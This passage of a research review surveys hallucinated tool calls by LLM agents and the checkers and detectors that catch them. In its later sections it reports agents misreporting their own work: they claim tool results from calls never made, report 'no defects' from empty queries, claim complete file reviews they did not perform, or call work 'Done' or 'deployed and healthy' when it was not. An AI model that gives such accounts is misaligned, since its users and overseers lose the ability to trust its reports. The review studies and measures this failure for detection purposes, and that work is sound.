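Missing files and wrong paths accounted for 43.3 per cent of the hallucinated calls, and missing Python packages or names for 41.9 per cent. Most of the rest broke the format a tool required. The developers also followed 1,606 cases to see whether the agent recovered. In about 70 per cent of them, it eventually ran a corrected version of the command, after a median of three extra steps and 22,400 tokens. In the rest, it never retried the command.

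StateMirror detected hallucinated calls in 79 of 475 runs with Qwen3.8 (17 per cent), though it misses some. The runs come from a 2024 dataset, and newer agents may do better.

### Is a reasonable guess a hallucination?

An agent that needs a project's settings might guess that they are in "config/settings.py" and try to open that file to check. If the file is missing, the call is hallucinated under the StateMirror definition, because a file has to exist before it can be read. Yet a human programmer might do the same, since a wrong guess does little harm and the error message would show that the file is missing.

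The guess is not a hallucination under the previous section's narrower definition, because the agent does not treat the path as established. The definitions differ because StateMirror compares the call with the environment, while the narrower definition compares it with what the agent had been given.

| Attempt to open a file | Compared with the environment | Compared with the context |
|---|---|---|
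| The agent guesses a path to find out, and the file is missing | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| The agent saw the file in a listing, but another program has since deleted it | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| The agent invents a path and relies on it, and the file is missing | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| The agent invents a path and relies on it, and the file happens to exist | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |

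The annotators recorded which condition was false but not why the agent made the call, so an unknown number of the 9,595 calls were sensible guesses or were based on well-founded but outdated beliefs.

StateMirror partly allows for this when it blocks calls. It lets through a test that fails because a package is missing, since the agent may be running the test to diagnose a problem. It would still block the guess about the settings file, but this does little harm because the warning gives the agent the information it was looking for. "Invalid call" would be a more accurate name for what StateMirror detects, though the name doesn't affect how useful the checker is.

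### Checking a call before it runs

StateMirror extracts the conditions from a command or piece of code and checks them against the project's files and installed packages, without running anything. If it cannot tell whether a condition holds, it lets the call through. Its evaluation used 2,508 suspect actions from four agent systems, 1,401 of which annotators had labelled as hallucinated.

| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
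|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 94.0 | 72.2 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus as a judge | 69.4 | 53.5 | 60.4 |
| Flagging every extracted condition without checking it | 57.9 | 97.9 | 72.8 |

Qwen3.7 Plus had the best F1 of the three judge models, but it did worse than flagging conditions without checking them. The judges saw only a condensed description of the project, so the comparison mostly shows the value of access to the files. StateMirror was also faster, with a median of 1.5 milliseconds per action against almost 18 seconds for Qwen3.7 Plus.

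More than half of the test actions were hallucinated, a much higher share than in ordinary runs, so precision could be lower in practice. In a live trial, however, 46 of StateMirror's 50 warnings were about calls that failed. In a further trial on 79 affected tasks, blocking the calls reduced running time by 15.8 per cent and token use by 11.8 per cent, but the agent solved 48 tasks with or without the blocking.

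A check of this kind cannot catch an argument that is valid but wrong. If the user asks about XY117 and the assistant looks up XY119, a real flight, every condition holds. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured how much damage such an error does. Agents did simulated tasks involving weather, calendars and medical records, once normally and once with one argument in the first call secretly replaced by a valid wrong one, such as Manchester for London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4 to 74.5 per cent. (It was high to begin with partly because the instructions did not give the format of each tool's arguments.)

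Gurram could measure this because a program recalculated the correct tool result and compared the agent's calls and answer with it. Three judge models scored the same runs by comparing each answer with a stored reference, and their scores showed a rise of only 2.5 percentage points. The references were descriptions such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", with no temperature in them, so comparing an answer with its reference could not reveal that a reported temperature was wrong.

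### Calls to tools that do not exist

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether models invent tools. They chose 296 tools and wrote two requests for each. In one test, the user asks for a tool by name but the model has no tools. In the other, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator when the question is about the weather. In both tests, the model should say it lacks the right tool. The table shows how often a judge model labeled the response a hallucination instead.

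| Standard and reasoning versions | No tool, standard (%) | No tool, reasoning (%) | Irrelevant tool, standard (%) | Irrelevant tool, reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.8 | 74.3 | 54.7 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.1 | 8.8 | 46.6 | 50.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 10.8 | 17.6 | 33.8 | 42.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 15.5 | 21.3 |

The reasoning version did worse in every comparison, though some differences were small. A controlled experiment provides better evidence. Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on tool tasks in two ways that differed only in whether the model had to write out its reasoning before acting. The hallucination rate in the no-tool test rose from 34.8 to 41.4 per cent after training without written reasoning, and to 90.2 per cent after training with it.

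The training tasks always came with the tools needed to solve them, so the model never earned a reward for declining, much as some benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". The missing reward can't be the whole explanation, because training on mathematics problems without tools also raised the rates.

The irrelevant-tool results are harder to interpret. The instructions in that test explained how to call tools "if needed", but not what to do if none was suitable, which may have encouraged some models to call the irrelevant one. In both tests, the judge also counted any direct answer to the question as a tool hallucination, even if it did not mention a tool.

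Yin and colleagues then trained the model with the 90.2 per cent rate to prefer honest replies. Its rate fell to 55.8 per cent, but its score on ordinary tool tasks dropped from 0.45 to 0.34. They call this trade-off unavoidable, but that conclusion is too strong because they tested only two remedies, this training and an extra line in the instructions.

One of their examples includes both kinds of failure. When asked to use a tool called get_restaurant_address, Qwen2.5 7B replied that it had done so and had found the restaurant at "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". The tool did not exist, and the model had made no call.

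### When the tool returns nothing useful

An invented argument can also lead to a false report. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes an agent that answered questions about a simulated factory. When asked about defects at the bonding station, the agent queried a station called "BOND-1". The real identifier was S4, so the database returned no rows. The agent reported that the station had no defects, but it had the highest defect rate on the line that week.

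The agent made two mistakes. It invented the identifier, and it treated "no rows" as "no defects", although an empty result can also mean that no such station exists. Reporting "I found no records for BOND-1" would have been accurate and given an engineer the chance to notice the wrong name.

Chethan then asked one model, Qwen3-32B, 72 questions. It invented 31 identifiers when it could write any identifier, and none when it had to choose from a list of valid ones, which made inventing one impossible. It also chose the correct station every time, though a list can't guarantee that. It is unclear how often an empty result led to false reassurance, because the paper's text attributes 27 empty results to invented identifiers, but its results table counts 27 under valid queries.

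Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, isolated the second mistake by using only valid calls and having the tool return nothing that could answer the question. They counted a reply as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning, or declined to answer but invented a reason. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 86 questions for each type of failure.

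| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies (%) |
|---|---|
| A server error | 0.0 |
| A timeout error | 0.0 |
| A result cut off before the value | 3.5 |
| An empty result | 8.1 |
| A result without the relevant field | 14.0 |
| An outdated result | 18.6 |
| A corrupted value | 23.3 |
| A redacted value | 45.3 |

The model reported failures when the tool signalled them, but often did not when a failed call returned "ok". The highest rates need careful interpretation because Sethi and colleagues count it as fabrication when a model copies an unusable value into its answer, as in "The current balance is #Zx!!". Someone who reads that their balance is "[REDACTED]" doesn't learn the amount but is unlikely to be misled about it. Two of the three highest rates are for failures that left such a value to copy.

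Instructing the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" as the retrieval status before answering reduced dishonest replies from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent overall. The model could evidently recognise most of the failures.

### When the result is good but the report is not

In the running example, the tool works properly and the assistant misreports what it returned. ToolHACE, the dataset built by Ivanov and colleagues, covers this kind of failure. It has five classes, four of which appear in the travel assistant's answer:

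| Part of the answer | ToolHACE class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "from Heathrow Terminal 5" | Correct | The tool result gives the same terminal |
| "leaves at 08:55" | Answer mismatch | The tool result gives 08:25 |
| "One seat is left" | Answer mismatch | The tool result gives 0 |
| "which opened in 2008" | Overgeneration | The tool result does not support it |
| "I have reserved it for you" | Missing tool | No available tool can make a reservation |

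The fifth class, undergeneration, covers omissions, such as the reply that gave a flight's time and terminal but left out the fact that it was full. ToolHACE assigns each dialogue only one dominant class, so the whole answer above, which contains three kinds of error, would be classified under just one of them.

Most of the dataset's 48,741 examples are artificial. Ivanov and colleagues started with correct answers from an existing collection of tool dialogues and often changed the tool result instead of the answer. To create a mismatch, they replaced values in the result, so an answer that gave a colour's red value as 184 became wrong. To create an overgeneration, they deleted the red value, so the same answer had no support. For missing tools, they added a sentence mentioning or offering an action that no available tool could perform. One advantage of this method is that the edit determines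 which words are wrong.

A detector trained on artificial errors can learn to recognise incidental clues instead of the errors themselves. In the first version of the dataset, 99 per cent of the missing-tool examples ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like". Ivanov and colleagues replaced these endings and added similar phrases to correct answers. They kept a test example only if at least two of three judge models accepted its labels. Ten people then checked 500 examples and agreed with 90 to 97 per cent of the labels, depending on the class.

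The table compares detectors on the test set. ModernBERT-large is a small model that labels tokens, and Qwen3.5-2B writes out the spans it identifies as wrong. The scores are averages over classes and exclude undergeneration.

| Detector | Training data | F1 for spans (%) | F1 for responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi 2.6, prompted | None | 67.8 | 65.9 |
| ModernBERT-large | PsiloQA | 4.9 | 29.9 |
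| ModernBERT-large | RAGTruth | 44.2 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | RAGTruth | 44.3 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Glaive, altered tool dialogues | 47.3 | 56.0 |
| ModernBERT-large | ToolHACE | 64.7 | 93.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | ToolHACE | 79.0 | 95.4 |

Detectors trained on other datasets did much worse than those trained on ToolHACE, and they also located spans less well than a prompted model with no special training. The span scores cover only hallucinated examples whose type the detector identified correctly, so they leave out the errors it missed.

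Ivanov and colleagues conclude that detectors need training data that involves tools, but their results only partly support this. Glaive's examples also involve tools, yet training on them made Qwen3.5-2B only slightly better at locating spans than training on RAGTruth did, and it made ModernBERT-large worse. A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that detectors do best on errors produced in the same way as those in their training data. Undergeneration made up 32.7 per cent of 2,155 hallucinated answers that small models produced naturally, more than any other class, but only 22.2 per cent of the artificial errors.

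The missing-tool examples also differ from the invented reservation. An offer such as "I can book that for you" raises a false hope, but "I have reserved it" may stop the traveller from booking a seat. A detector trained mostly on offers may not be reliable on claims of completed actions.

### Claims to have finished the job

False claims of completed work are common even among strong coding agents. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service. All the files fitted within each model's context limit. Software identified which files the agent had opened from the record of its tool calls. The test was lenient, because a file counted as covered if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file. A judge model compared the agent's final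 report with this record.

| Model | Covered every file (%) | Admitted a gap (%) | Did not mention the gap (%) | Claimed a complete review (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| All twelve models | 32.1 | 13.3 | 18.7 | 35.9 |

The ranking here also depends on what is counted. Grok-4.6 made the fewest false claims of a complete review, but it usually did not mention the files it had skipped. If this omission counts as misleading, 76 per cent of its incomplete reviews were misleading, compared with 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

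Smyth and colleagues distinguish overclaiming from hallucination on the grounds that researchers judge hallucination against the input or world knowledge, and overclaiming against the agent's own record of tool use. But that record is part of the agent's context, so a false claim to have read every file contradicts the context and is a hallucination on a context-level account. Failing to mention that some files went unread is an omission, which most definitions of hallucination don't cover.

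Reports from ordinary work have similar problems. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and found that 37.2 per cent contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them, 69.3 per cent overstated what the work had achieved.

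Many of these claims accompanied real work. One agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository, leaving the user's request unfinished. Another reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy", but the successful health check had tested the previous version.

False reports of tool results sometimes begin with the software around the model. Gurram found that agents reported tool results when no call had run in up to 42.5 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The main reason was that a model could write a call and a final answer in a single output, and the software would accept the answer and end the task without running the call. Stopping the model as soon as it writes a call would prevent this.

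### What a judge needs to see

A wrong argument in a tool call is often easy to locate. If a user asks about XY117 and the assistant calls its lookup tool with "XY119", the error is in that argument, and a program can find it by comparing the call with the request. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) describes a detector that uses the structure of a tool call. It reads the model's internal state at the start of the tool's name, across the arguments and at the closing bracket, then outputs one classification for the whole call. Its training labels come from comparing the name and arguments with those of a correct call. This works less well if several different calls would be acceptable, or if the error is a missing argument, which has no tokens.

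A claim to have acted is different, because the same words can be true or false depending on what happened earlier. Suppose the assistant now has a reservation tool in some versions of the example:

| Record of calls | "I have reserved it for you" | ToolHACE class |
|---|---|---|
| There is no reservation tool | False | Missing tool |
| There is a tool, but the assistant never called it | False | Unclear |
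| The assistant called it for XY117 and received an error | False | Answer mismatch |
| The assistant reserved a seat on XY119 | False | Answer mismatch |
| The assistant reserved a seat on XY117, then cancelled it | Misleading, as the reservation no longer exists | Answer mismatch |
| The assistant reserved a seat on XY117 and kept it | True | Correct |

The second row's class is unclear because ToolHACE defines a missing tool as an unavailable tool, while its definition of overgeneration excludes claims about using tools. Elsewhere, Ivanov and colleagues write that the missing-tool class also covers tools the model never called, which would be the more useful rule.

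A detector given only the sentence, or only the latest tool result, cannot distinguish all six cases. It needs the list of tools and every relevant call and result in order. Checking the claim "I have read every file" also requires confirming that no file is missing from the record.

A program can do much of this checking when the claim matches a specific kind of call. It can search for a successful reservation of XY117 with no later cancellation, as Smyth and colleagues' software searched for unopened files. For claims such as "Done" or "healthy", the judge first has to work out what the word refers to. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the complete report, the earlier record and checks based on the errors they had catalogued. It found 87.0 per cent of the unfaithful claims, with a precision of 90.9 per cent. With only a general request to look for unfaithful claims, the same model found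 59.7 per cent, with a precision of 78.8 per cent.
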